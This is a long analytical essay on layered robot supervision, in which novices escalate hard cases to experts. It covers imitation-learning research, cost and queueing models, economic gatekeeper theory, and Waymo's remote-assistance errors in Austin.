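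In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always chose clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Over three runs per method, IIFL averaged 36.3 successes, the ordinary interactive version 7.0, and an energy-based policy without interactive training 20.3. IIFL didn't reduce collisions compared with the non-interactive policy (37.0 against 35.3), and it needed 82 times as much computing as an ordinary policy to choose an action. Datta and colleagues planned to try diffusion policies next, which can also represent several valid actions.

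IIFL assumes that every supervisor is optimal or nearly so, so these experiments test differences in style more than in skill. If a novice often clips the corner of the obstacle, an energy-based policy may learn that as another valid route. A layered team therefore needs a way to remove bad actions from its dataset before training a model to preserve the variety among the rest.

### Alternatives from novices, checked by researchers

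*CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) combines variety with checking. An expert first demonstrates a task on a real robot. People at home then see key moments from the recording on a web page and pose a virtual robot arm to show other good ways to proceed. Of the 47 participants, 79% had no experience with robot arms. A typical answer took 7 to 12 seconds on the four tasks with timing records.

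Average success across five real tasks rose from 38.7% to 74.2% when each key moment had ten actions instead of one. When the researchers replaced the novices' alternatives with random variations on the expert's action, matched to the spread of the novices' answers, success reached only 43.3%, so the novices supplied useful information and not just more data.

However, the researchers checked every answer and accepted between 51% and 98%, depending on the task. They rejected physically impossible actions and workable ones that didn't fit the strategy they had chosen. The second restriction matters because the robot never carried out the novices' alternatives, so if it later chooses one, it may reach a situation for which it has no data. For the same reason, training gave the expert's executed actions more weight than these alternatives. The method took about 1.5 times as much total human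 time as extra expert demonstrations to reach the same performance. It saves robot time, but it saves money only if novice hours are cheap enough and the checking doesn't need a costly expert.

### Whether to discard weak demonstrations

Checking all the demonstrations in a large dataset by hand takes too long, so many teams score them automatically and discard the worst. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations. After correction for multiple comparisons, no filter did significantly better than training on everything. On Square, training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7% success, compared with 76.5% for the shortest 150 and 70.7% for a random 150. Length was thus a useful guide to quality, but adding the longer half still raised success. This is consistent with the finding by Guo and colleagues that mixing operators makes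 each demonstration less valuable, because a dataset can still gain from having more demonstrations even when each is worth less.

A bad filter can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. One that favoured diverse movements kept 75 demonstrations, of which 51 came from the lower-skill operators and two from the higher-skill ones. The policy trained on them succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one trained on 75 demonstrations chosen at random. The evaluation method can also make a filter appear to help. Keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7% when Xu and colleagues reported the best result from any point in training, but lowered it from 80.5% to 79.5% when they used the final policy and more test runs.

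Weak demonstrations did far more damage in a long task on a real robot. In *WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), two robot arms learned to take a crumpled T-shirt from a bin and fold it. The table shows successes out of 20 as the training data included slower demonstrations.

| Longest demonstration allowed | Ordinary behaviour cloning | Weighting by progress |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 | 20 |
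| 90 seconds | 2 | 19 |
| 120 seconds | 0 | 14 |

The weights come from a model that learns to recognise progress without human labels. It trains on successful demonstrations played at varying speeds, sometimes in reverse, and predicts how far the video has moved forwards or backwards. At normal speed, a pause then scores near zero and a dropped shirt scores below zero. The robot's training leaves out moments that score below a threshold and gives more weight to faster progress. Like HELP's segmentation of recordings, this keeps a good recovery while removing the fumble that made it necessary.

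The method reduced the harm from slow demonstrations, but adding them still lowered performance. The weighted policy folded 56 shirts an hour when trained on only the fastest demonstrations and 27 when the limit on their length rose to 90 seconds. Ordinary cloning on the fastest set folded 32, which was also better than the weighted policy with the 90-second limit. For similar tasks, a team that already has enough good demonstrations may do better to leave out the slow ones. Length is also an imperfect measure of a supervisor's skill, since an expert may be slow out of care or a novice fast by luck.

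### Using the good part of a weak demonstration

A common compromise keeps weak data but reduces its influence. With a weight α between 0 and 1, training minimises

α × (error on expert data) + (1 − α) × (error on weaker data)

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) objects that the resulting policy still partly imitates the weaker data, however well α is chosen. It suggests separating the good aspects of a demonstration from the bad ones. For example, a novice may know which bin the block goes in but move the gripper clumsily.

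Diffusion policies can learn the overall route and the fine movements from different data. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded movements and the network learns to remove it. Heavy noise hides small details, so the network learns mainly the overall route. Light noise leaves the route visible, and the network learns fine movements. Wei and colleagues use expert data at every noise level, but restrict clumsy data to heavy noise, where it looks almost the same as expert data. They use data with good grasps but the wrong overall task at light noise instead.

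The method did up to 33% better than the usual weighting on two real tasks, with a large and varied public collection as the weaker data. The other tests covered noisy movements, simulated data and demonstrations of the wrong task. The idea fits layered supervision well, but none of the tests compared novice and expert supervisors directly.

Amin and colleagues keep all of their data, including the robot's own runs, and label each action with an estimate of how much better or worse than expected it was. The policy learns how actions differ with this estimate, and the robot then runs with the estimate set to the value for good actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, though those gains also reflect extra practice and expert corrections. The approach suits a layered team because the estimate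 applies to the action instead of the person, so a novice's good rescue can count for more than an expert's poor one.

Experts' opinions of a demonstration can mislead too. *CUPID* (2025) reports that the demonstrations people judge to be better do not always produce the best policy. In one box-tucking task, selecting the higher-quality demonstrations made performance worse because they taught a strategy that failed under test conditions.

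### Labels from interventions

Interventions add another problem, because the available labels depend on who intervenes and when. In a test of *I3L* (2026), three operators with varying experience taught a robot to hang mugs. After the first round, one had been in control 34.6% of the time and the other two about 16% each. All three figures fell with further training, to between 11.8% and 19.9%. If their corrections went into one dataset with equal weight per second, the operator who intervened most would have the most influence, even if that person was not the best teacher.

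A late intervention shows the robot how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found in simulation that policies generally learned less from delayed interventions than from prompt ones. Their method uses rough information about the delay to learn which situations tend to lead to an intervention, and trains the policy to avoid them. Escalating from novice to expert makes such delays likely. If a novice spends a minute trying to free a gripper before calling the expert, the expert's labels start from wherever the novice left it.

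*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how a person decides whether to intervene, so that leaving the robot alone counts as weak evidence that its action was acceptable. With this evidence, a policy could learn from just a handful of interventions. In a layered team, the model would need separate settings for each level of supervisor, because a novice may leave the robot alone without noticing a problem.

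### When experts label only the hard cases

A system that escalates well gives experts an unusual sample of cases. Younesian and colleagues, for example, send only the most informative 10% of cases to an expert for relabelling. This uses the expert's time well, but it makes the expert's labels unrepresentative of the work as a whole.

Suppose novices label 1,000 cases and get 2% of the 900 easy ones and 42% of the 100 hard ones wrong, or 6% overall. If an expert labels only the hard cases, comparing the two sets of labels suggests that novices are wrong 42% of the time. The log-odds rule would then give every novice label a weight of 0.32, instead of the 2.75 that corresponds to a 6% error rate, and the learner would give far too little weight to the 882 correct labels on easy cases. A policy trained only on the expert's labels would have plenty of examples of mugs wedged behind jugs but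 none of a mug standing by itself.

The correction is to give every case some chance of reaching the expert and to record that chance. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that case *i* gets an expert label, *N* the total number of cases, and ℓᵢ the policy's error on case *i* measured against that label. Training then minimises

(1/*N*) × Σ ℓᵢ / *q*ᵢ, summed over the cases with expert labels

A case with a one-in-twenty chance of being sent to the expert counts twenty times if it is sent, to make up for similar cases that were not. On average, the weighted error equals the policy's error measured against expert labels for every case.

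In the example, the expert could label all 100 hard cases and a random 5% of the easy ones, or 45. If the expert finds 42 novice mistakes among the hard cases and one among the easy ones, the unweighted error rate is 43 out of 145, or 30%. The weighted estimate counts each easy mistake as 20, which gives (42 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 6.2%, close to the true 6%. But finding no easy mistakes would have given 4.2%, and finding two would have given 8.2%. Limiting the largest weights makes the estimate vary less but brings back some of the bias.

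It would be wasteful to train on only those 145 expert labels when novices have labelled all 1,000 cases. The learner can instead start with the average error measured against the novices' labels and add a correction:

(1/*N*) × Σ (error against the expert's label − error against the novice's label) / *q*ᵢ

again summed over the cases with expert labels. Where the two labels agree, the correction is zero, so the large weights matter only where they differ. This works well for measuring a policy's error. As a training target it can be unstable, because it rewards the policy for moving away from some novice labels. A simpler choice for training is to replace the novice's label wherever an expert's exists and count each case once. Yang and colleagues did this with their medical abstracts. It keeps easy and hard cases in their natural proportions but leaves in the mistakes that novices made on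 cases the expert didn't see.

Weighting cannot help with a kind of case that never reaches an expert, because its *q*ᵢ is zero. The recorded probability must also reflect why novices actually escalate cases. If they call for help when they feel through the controls that the gripper is slipping, but the system records only camera images, two cases that look identical may have had very different chances of reaching the expert. Selecting some of the expert's cases at random avoids this problem, because their selection probabilities are then known exactly.

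## Counting expert time, money and errors

Having novices supervise first and pass hard cases to experts saves expert hours, but it adds novice wages, handovers, mistakes and audits, in which experts check a random sample of the cases that novices settled. A hypothetical example shows how these add up.

### A day with 1,000 requests

Suppose a fleet of robots makes 1,000 requests for help a day and experts answer them all. Each answer takes 3 minutes, experts are paid $90 an hour, and 2% of their answers are wrong. Answering a day's requests then takes 50 expert hours, costs $4,500 and produces 20 errors.

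Now suppose novices see every request first. They spend 3 minutes on each at $15 an hour, pass 15% to experts, and get 6% of the rest wrong. Experts spend 4 minutes on each case passed to them, because they have to find out what the novice already tried. They also audit 5% of the cases that novices settled, spending 3 minutes on each, and notice and correct 98% of the mistakes in the audited cases.

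| Work | Cases | Hours | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices look at every request | 1,000 | 50 | $750 | 48.45, in settled cases that nobody audits |
| Experts take the escalated cases | 150 | 10 | $900 | 3 |
| Experts audit settled cases | 42.5 | 2.1 | $191 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 12.1 expert, 50 novice | $1,841 | 51.5 |

Expert time falls by three quarters and cost by 59%, while errors more than double. Layered supervision saves $2,659 but adds 31.5 errors, so it is worthwhile only if each extra error costs less than about $84 (2,659 ÷ 31.5). The escalation rule gave a higher threshold of $150 for a single case with the same error rates, because the novice's time had already been spent and the expert needed an extra minute to take over.

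The example assumes that an audit can undo a mistake. An audit can correct a wrong label before it goes into training, but it cannot undo a broken beaker. If every audit comes too late, 54 errors remain and the limit falls to $78.

### How many cases novices can pass up

Let *e* be the escalation rate. Experts spend 4 minutes on each escalated case and an average of 0.15 minutes (5% of 3) on each settled one, so layered supervision saves expert time while

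4*e* + 0.15(1 − *e*) < 3

which means *e* < 2.85 ÷ 3.85, or about 74%. To save money it must also cover the novices' wages. Three novice minutes cost as much as half an expert minute, so the right side drops from 3 to 2.5, and the limit becomes 2.35 ÷ 3.85, or about 61%. Between 61% and 74%, the arrangement costs more than using experts alone but still frees some of their time. A laboratory that cannot hire a second expert at any price might accept that.

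Both limits ignore errors. They are also lenient, since novices who escalate 60% of their cases to experts are hardly doing the job. In practice, errors will usually make the arrangement unworkable long before the escalation rate does.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how the $84 limit changes when one assumption is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Limit if halved | Limit if doubled |
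|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' error rate on cases they keep | 6% | $367 | $33 |
| Experts' error rate | 2% | $67 | $183 |
| Expert minutes per escalated case | 4 | $99 | $56 |
| Novices' hourly wage | $15 | $96 | $61 |
| Escalation rate | 15% | $90 | $69 |
| Share of settled cases audited | 5% | $84 | $85 |

The error rates matter far more than the wages, so measuring the novices' error rate should take priority over negotiating their pay. The audit share barely changes the limit because the cost of audits nearly cancels out the benefit of the errors they correct. Audits are useful mainly because they measure the 6% figure, which this calculation requires.

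In practice, the assumptions are related. A novice who escalates more cases should get fewer of the remaining ones wrong, so the escalation row probably overstates the drawbacks of extra escalation. The example also favors layered supervision by assuming that experts have the same 2% error rate on escalated cases as on all others. If experts get 10% of those 150 cases wrong and 0.6% of the others, they still make 20 errors when working alone, but the layered total rises to 63.5 errors and the limit falls to $61.

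### Training and turnover

Fifty hours of novice work a day needs about eight people on eight-hour shifts, allowing for some slack. Suppose each new novice trains for 40 hours, 10 of them with an expert, at a total cost of $1,500. If novices stay for 100 working days, training costs $120 a day across the team. If they stay for 20 days, it costs $600 a day and takes four hours of expert time daily. The limit falls from $84 to $81 in the first case and to $65 in the second.

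New novices probably also make more mistakes. If they get 12% of their kept cases wrong in their first ten days and 6% after that, their average error rate is 6.6% over a stay of 100 days and 9% over a stay of 20. The limits are then $70 and $37. These training figures are assumptions, but they suggest that high turnover does as much harm through beginners' errors as through the cost of training.

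### Waiting for an expert

The example so far includes only minutes of work. But a robot that stops mid-task also has to wait for a free expert, and experts have to be on duty without knowing when the next case will come.

The 150 escalated cases need 10 hours of expert work. One expert on an eight-hour shift can't keep up, so the queue would grow all day. Two experts would be busy 62.5% of the time, leaving room for the audits. If cases arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the standard formula for two servers gives an average wait of

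handling time × ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²) = 4 × 0.39 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 2.6 minutes

where ρ is the share of time that each expert is busy. Six experts who were just as busy would keep a robot waiting only about 24 seconds, because one of them is more likely to be free. Layered supervision shrinks the expert team, and a small team needs proportionally more idle time to answer quickly.

Each escalated case therefore keeps a robot stopped for about 6.6 minutes longer than a case the novice settles, a total of 16.4 robot-hours a day. If a stopped robot costs $30 an hour, the delay reduces the daily saving by $492. If it holds up a production line and costs $300 an hour, the delay costs $4,920 a day and the arrangement no longer saves money.

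Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2005), in *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre*, reached the same conclusion for telephone services. They chose staffing levels and referral rates to minimise the combined cost of staffing, waiting and failed attempts by first-line staff, then compared the best two-level centre with one staffed only by experts. When waiting is expensive, the experts-only centre is better unless the first-line staff are highly skilled.

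Workload also affects how many cases people refer to experts. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016) studied 16,355 births at a British maternity hospital, where midwives deliver babies themselves or refer the mother to a doctor. When the number of patients per midwife rose from 0.39 to 1.90 (from two standard deviations below the mean to two above), mothers with complex needs were 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery. The midwives were on fixed salaries, so pay does not explain the change.

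If novices' escalations rose by the same proportion, from 150 a day to 171, the two experts would be busy 71% of the time and the average wait would rise from 2.6 to 4.2 minutes. A staffing plan based on the average escalation rate will therefore lead to the longest waits on the busiest days.

### Many robots and few supervisors

Robotics has its own measure of what supervision achieves. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied fleets in which all the robots share one policy and a much smaller group of people helps them. Whatever a person demonstrates on one robot becomes training data for all of them.

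Fleet-DAgger assigns people to robots with a priority function, which gives each robot a score based on its current situation and the current policy. At every time step:

1. It scores all the robots.
2. Anyone in the middle of a reset, or who has not yet spent a minimum time steering a robot, stays there.
3. Anyone whose robot still has high priority also stays.
4. Free supervisors go to the robots with the highest scores that have no helper.
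5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

Hoque and colleagues propose a priority function, C.U.R., that puts stuck robots first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because a new policy would only get them stuck again and people's time is better spent recording demonstrations.

They judge an allocation by its return on human effort. With *N* robots and *M* supervisors, this is the expected value of

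(*M* / *N*) × (Σ *r*ₜ) / (1 + Σ *h*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the reward that the whole fleet earns at time step *t*, *h*ₜ is the number of people helping a robot at that step, and the sums run over the whole period. The 1 prevents division by zero. In the experiments, a completed task earned a reward of 1 and human time was in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 2,000 tasks using 50,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 2,000 ÷ 501, or about 0.40.

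In simulations with 100 robots, ten programs acting as supervisors and 10,000 time steps, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four and turning a cube in a robot hand. Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors between 1 and 50. On the walking tasks, robots got stuck faster than a single supervisor could free them, so it spent all its time resetting them. Fifty supervisors achieved about as much as 25, and ten gave the highest return.

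A high return during training did not always mean a better policy. When the trained policies ran for another 10,000 steps with people only resetting stuck robots, the cube-turning policy trained with C.U.R. succeeded 6,033 times, compared with 7,360 for the policy trained by giving help to robots at random.

In the physical test, two people supervised four robot arms pushing cubes. C.U.R. did best on every measure, but by a small margin over three short runs. One likely reason for the small margin is that people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which created the false uncertainty that IIFL was later designed to avoid.

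### Weighting human effort by cost

Return on human effort suits the setting Hoque and colleagues designed it for, where all supervisors are equally skilled and can switch robots instantly. It works badly for layered supervision because it counts a novice's minute the same as an expert's. In the example, experts alone settle 980 requests correctly in 3,000 minutes, or 0.33 a minute. A team of novices and experts settles 948.5 correctly in 3,727.5 minutes, or 0.25 a minute. By this measure, layered supervision is 22% worse, although it costs less than half as much.

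The measure also leaves out idle time. Because of the factor *M*/*N*, hiring more supervisors who never help anyone would actually raise the score.

Datta and colleagues used the same formula with supervisors who worked in different styles. In their cube-stacking simulation, IIFL had a return of 7.84, compared with 2.30 for the version with ordinary policies. Each interactive method's return in that test was exactly one hundredth of its average reward, which implies that they all used the same amount of supervisors' time. IIFL's higher return therefore came from higher reward rather than less supervision.

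A version for layered supervision could divide the number of successes *S* by everything the operation pays for:

*S* / (*w*₁*H*₁ + *w*₂*H*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*H*ₖ + *C* × *E*)

Here *w*ⱼ is the hourly cost of a supervisor at level *j*, *H*ⱼ is the total paid hours at that level (including training, audits and waiting for calls), *E* is the number of errors and *C* is the cost of each error. The factor *M*/*N* is no longer needed because paid hours already reflect the size of the team.

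| Cost of an error | Experts only, successes per dollar | Layered, successes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| $50 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| $100 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The two arrangements tie at about $78 instead of $84 because the ratio counts each error twice, as a cost and as a lost success. Comparing total costs is cleaner when choosing between two ways of handling the same requests. The ratio is more useful for tracking one fleet as its number of tasks changes over time.

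Herde and colleagues point out that when a supervisor's time is the main expense, nobody knows what a label costs until the work is finished. A team would therefore have to record actual times by supervisor level and type of case for a few weeks before relying on any such total.

### Workers who pass up what they cannot solve

Economists have studied a similar division of labour since 2000 under the name of knowledge-based hierarchies. In their model, workers meet some problems often and others rarely. Learning to solve more kinds of problem is costly, and so is finding someone else who can solve them. The best organisation then has production workers who learn to solve the common problems and specialists who learn to solve the rare ones, with workers passing anything they can't solve up a level.

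The number of workers one specialist can support follows directly. If workers pass up a share *q* of their problems, and helping takes *h* times as long as the worker's own attempt, a specialist can support

1 / (*q* × *h*)

workers. In the example, *q* is 0.15 and *h* is 4/3, so one expert supports five novices. If novices learned enough to pass up only 10%, one expert could support 7.5.

How much novices should learn depends on the price of knowledge and the price of help. As an illustration, suppose a novice with *z* units of knowledge fails to recognise a share e^(−*z*) of problems, each unit costs *k* per request once the training bill is spread over all the requests the novice handles, and help costs *H* per case. The cost per request is

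*kz* + *H*e^(−*z*)

which is lowest when the share passed up, e^(−*z*), equals *k*/*H*. If help costs $6 and a unit of knowledge costs $0.90 per request, novices should pass up 15%. If turnover doubles and each novice stays half as long, *k* becomes $1.80 and the best share is 30%. A better handover screen that cuts the cost of help to $4.50 raises the best share from 15% to 20%, because there is less reason to teach novices things an expert can cheaply tell them.

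The review *Knowledge-based hierarchies* describes how studies of wages, productivity and trade have used this model, and reports that the small empirical literature has so far confirmed many of its main implications. The model's weak point for robots is its assumption that workers know which problems they can't solve. A worker in the model either solves a problem or passes it to a higher level, whereas the novices in the example settle 51 cases wrongly without realising it.

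### Gatekeepers who treat or refer

In a second model, workers can try and fail. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, consider a gatekeeper, such as a family doctor, who diagnoses each customer's problem and either treats it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper's treatment is less likely to work on more complex problems. Shumsky and Pinker derive the best referral rate for the firm from the costs of treatment at each level.

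A simple version shows how such a rate arises. Let *g* be the cost of the gatekeeper's attempt, *s* the cost of the specialist, *m* the extra harm of a failed attempt, and *f* the chance that the attempt works. A failed case goes to the specialist anyway, so treating is cheaper than referring when

*g* + (1 − *f*)(*s* + *m*) < *s*, or *f* > (*g* + *m*) / (*s* + *m*)

If an attempt costs $0.75, a specialist costs $6 and a failed attempt does $3 of harm, the gatekeeper should try any case with a better than 42% chance of success. If a failure does $30 of harm, the chance has to be above 85%. When the chance of success falls evenly from 100% for the simplest case to zero for the hardest, this increase in harm raises the best share of cases to refer without an attempt from 42% to 85%. This version assumes that everyone notices a failure, so it fits a gripper that stays stuck better than a wrong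 label that nobody notices.

The gatekeeper knows how complex a case is and how able they are to treat it, but the firm does not. A fee for every case rewards gatekeepers for referring slow ones, while a financial penalty for every referral rewards them for attempting cases that are too hard. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need a bonus for the number of customers served. When gatekeepers differ in ability, the firm may be able to let each type choose between two contracts, or find a single contract that leads both types to the right decisions.

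Doctors' referrals respond to pay, though not always in the same direction. Medical Xpress' *How family physicians are paid is linked to their rate of referral* (2018) describes a Canadian study of family doctors who switched from being paid mainly for each service to being paid mainly a fixed yearly amount per patient. Their referrals to specialists rose by more than 5%. A rise would be expected because an extra appointment earns the doctor less under the second system, but evidence from the system's early years had shown a fall.

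Call centres are closer to robot supervision because managers can change the rules quickly. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes an American bank where agents' transfer rates for calls about access to online banking ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard, tied to bonuses and shift assignments, that encouraged agents to transfer slow problems quickly and handle short ones themselves. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. The fall doesn't show whether agents stopped making needless transfers or started keeping calls they should have passed on.

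Hathaway and colleagues then tested the effect of pay in a controlled experiment. Participants handled requests, and when a first attempt failed they could spend time on a second or transfer the request. Some earned a fixed reward for each request they solved, and others also paid a penalty for each transfer. Participants with the penalty transferred less often than the money alone could explain. Those with only the reward sometimes transferred when they should have tried again and sometimes tried again when they should have transferred, with no consistent bias.

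The result is a reason not to fine novices for calling an expert, since a missed escalation can cost far more than a needless call. Even a penalty of a dollar or two could discourage more calls than the manager intended. Paying novices for the cases an audit shows they got right gives them a reason to leave the ones they would probably get wrong to an expert.

Buying supervision from a contractor creates similar problems. *Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012) finds that a client can write an ideal contract when it outsources only the gatekeepers or only the experts, but that such a contract may not exist when one contractor supplies both.

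Another solution is to let a program decide which cases go up. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares what this gains with what it loses. A human gatekeeper picks up useful information that never reaches the program's data, but the same privacy makes it hard to stop pay from distorting the gatekeeper's decisions. The program is the better choice when

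|*a*| > *c*(*v*) × √*v*

where *a* is the size of the distortion, *v* is the variance of the information that only the human has, and *c*(*v*) is a correction for how many borderline cases there are. A novice who can feel a gripper slipping has a lot of private information, while one who answers questions about camera images has hardly any. A mixed system, in which a program screens cases before the human sees them, reduces the number of hard cases that gatekeepers wrongly keep but not the number of easy ones that they needlessly refer.

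### When the robot learns the routine cases

The hierarchy and gatekeeper models both assume that the mix of problems stays the same. A learning robot changes the mix, because training on routine cases is supposed to end its requests for help with them. Suppose the example's 1,000 requests consist of 850 routine ones, which novices handle, and 150 hard ones, which they pass to experts. The table shows what happens as the robot learns to handle the routine cases without help.

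| Routine requests the robot no longer makes | Requests left | Escalation rate | Daily cost, experts only | Daily cost, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15% | $4,500 | $1,841 |
| 50% | 575 | 26% | $2,588 | $1,427 |
| 80% | 320 | 47% | $1,440 | $1,178 |
| 90% | 235 | 64% | $1,058 | $1,095 |

The escalation rate quadruples even though the novices work exactly as before, so a manager who judged them by that rate would penalise them for the robot's progress. The layered team's expert time falls only from 12.1 hours a day to 10.2, because most of it is spent on the 150 hard cases. Once the robot has learned about 89% of the routine work, the escalation rate passes the 61% limit and it becomes cheaper to send everything straight to experts. That point comes later if hard cases take experts more than 3 minutes even without a handover.

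Fleet-DAgger includes a robot that learns, but it treats all supervisors as alike. A model of layered supervision would need both a robot that learns and supervisors who differ in skill, since the best use of an expert's hour may be to teach the robot something that prevents many future requests. Until someone builds such a model, a team can repeat the calculation whenever the robot's policy changes, using the latest counts of requests and escalations.

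## Finding the errors that experts never see

The central weakness of layered supervision is the missed escalation. Novice supervisors can call an expert when they are unsure about a case, but a novice who is confident in a wrong answer simply records it. The case never reaches the expert, and the day's figures look slightly better than if the novice had asked.

In the example of a fleet that makes 1,000 requests for help a day, novices escalate 150 to experts and settle the other 850, getting 51 of those wrong. Suppose the novices become overconfident and keep 100 of the hard cases they used to escalate. Experts' time on escalated cases falls from 10 hours a day to 3.3. But if novices get 42% of those 100 cases wrong, where experts would have got 2% wrong, the fleet makes 40 more errors a day. The escalation rate, the experts' hours and the wage bill all fall, so a manager who looked only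 at those would conclude that the novices were learning.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance for driverless vehicles is a public example. Operators employ people in distant offices to help when a vehicle meets something ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how specialists at the truck company Aurora give a truck information or advice when it requests help, for example at an unusual road closure, but cannot steer it.

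Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, divides this work into levels. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said about half of its agents were in the Philippines and the rest were at US centres in Arizona and Michigan. Software assigns each request to a free agent certified for that type. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The most senior agents form the Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States and deals with collisions, police and towing.

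Agents don't watch the vehicles continuously. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent who receives a question can watch and rewind video from the car's outside cameras and view a 3D model of the car's surroundings. A typical question is which lane a row of traffic cones closes. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came towards a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next:

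1. The car stopped, the first vehicle to do so. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

There was no crash, but the car had stopped correctly and asked for help at a sensible moment, and the help it received led it to commit a traffic violation. The question was yes-or-no, the kind that needs the least skill to answer, and the wrong answer sent the car past children boarding a bus. In robot training, a wrong yes or no may only mislabel one attempt. The harm an error does therefore depends on what the robot does with the answer as well as on the type of question.

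The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and does not give the agent's level. The agent's location in Novi doesn't reveal it either, because Novi may house both levels. The NTSB also reports that another agent in Novi called the emergency services after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, which sounds like work for the Event Response Team. The Austin case shows that a confident wrong answer can pass through remote assistance unchecked, but it isn't evidence that junior agents make more such mistakes than senior ones.

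### What investigators have found since

The January error differed from an earlier fault in Waymo's software. In the earlier case, some cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again because the software classified them as blocking the bus, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025.

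The violations continued, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB began looking into another Austin incident, from 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Their causes are still undetermined, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how many involved an agent's answer. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The NTSB was still investigating in November.

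The Austin incidents came to light largely because the city's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out these cameras in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* and notes that reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders. Koopman also asks whether other companies would know of such violations before the public did. Waymo can find some of them itself. Its field monitoring, not a citation, identified the first known case of the software fault, which happened on 22 September 2025. It is not known whether Waymo's quality checks would have found the agent's "No".

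### The Senate inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance on 3 February 2026, a month before the NTSB published its account. His office reported his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table lists them alongside what the companies wrote.

| Markey's criticism | The companies' position |
|---|---|
| No company would disclose how often people help its vehicles. | Waymo considers the raw number of requests irrelevant to performance, because most resolve themselves before an agent answers. May Mobility argues that figures from different companies aren't comparable. |
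| Only Waymo uses agents overseas. | Waymo trains them on local road rules, and its US team handles the most complex tasks. |
| About half of Waymo's agents need no US driving licence. | They need a Philippine licence and a clean driving record. |
| Average delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way, with no common standard. | The vehicle does the driving, so a short delay matters far less than it would for someone steering remotely. |
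| The Austin incident casts doubt on the claim that vehicles ignore dangerous advice. | The vehicle checks advice against current conditions and can reject it. |

The criticisms of overseas staffing may be fair in general, but they don't explain the Austin error, since that answer came from Michigan. A short delay probably didn't cause it either, because the car was stopped and the stop arms were still out when it drove on.

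Markey's last criticism is the strongest. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But when a car requests a fact because its sensor reading is uncertain, it has no equally good way to check the reply. The ability to reject advice therefore protects much better against a bad path than against a wrong "No".

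Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo and May Mobility withheld this information as confidential, while Motional, another driverless-car company, reported no such incidents. This information would help more in judging layered supervision than the number of requests for help. A low number could mean that the vehicles seldom need help or that they fail to detect when they do, and it does not measure how often the help is wrong. In a statement published with the findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a request for NHTSA to investigate and said the senator was working on legislation.

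### When a wrong answer becomes training data

The Austin answer was help during operation, which is different from teaching. Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice for the car on the road, but it doesn't state in its letter or its two posts on remote assistance whether those answers also train the driving system. At Motional, help and teaching can overlap. The company wrote in its letter to Markey that path plans reviewed by people "can become high-confidence training data" and so reduce the need for help.

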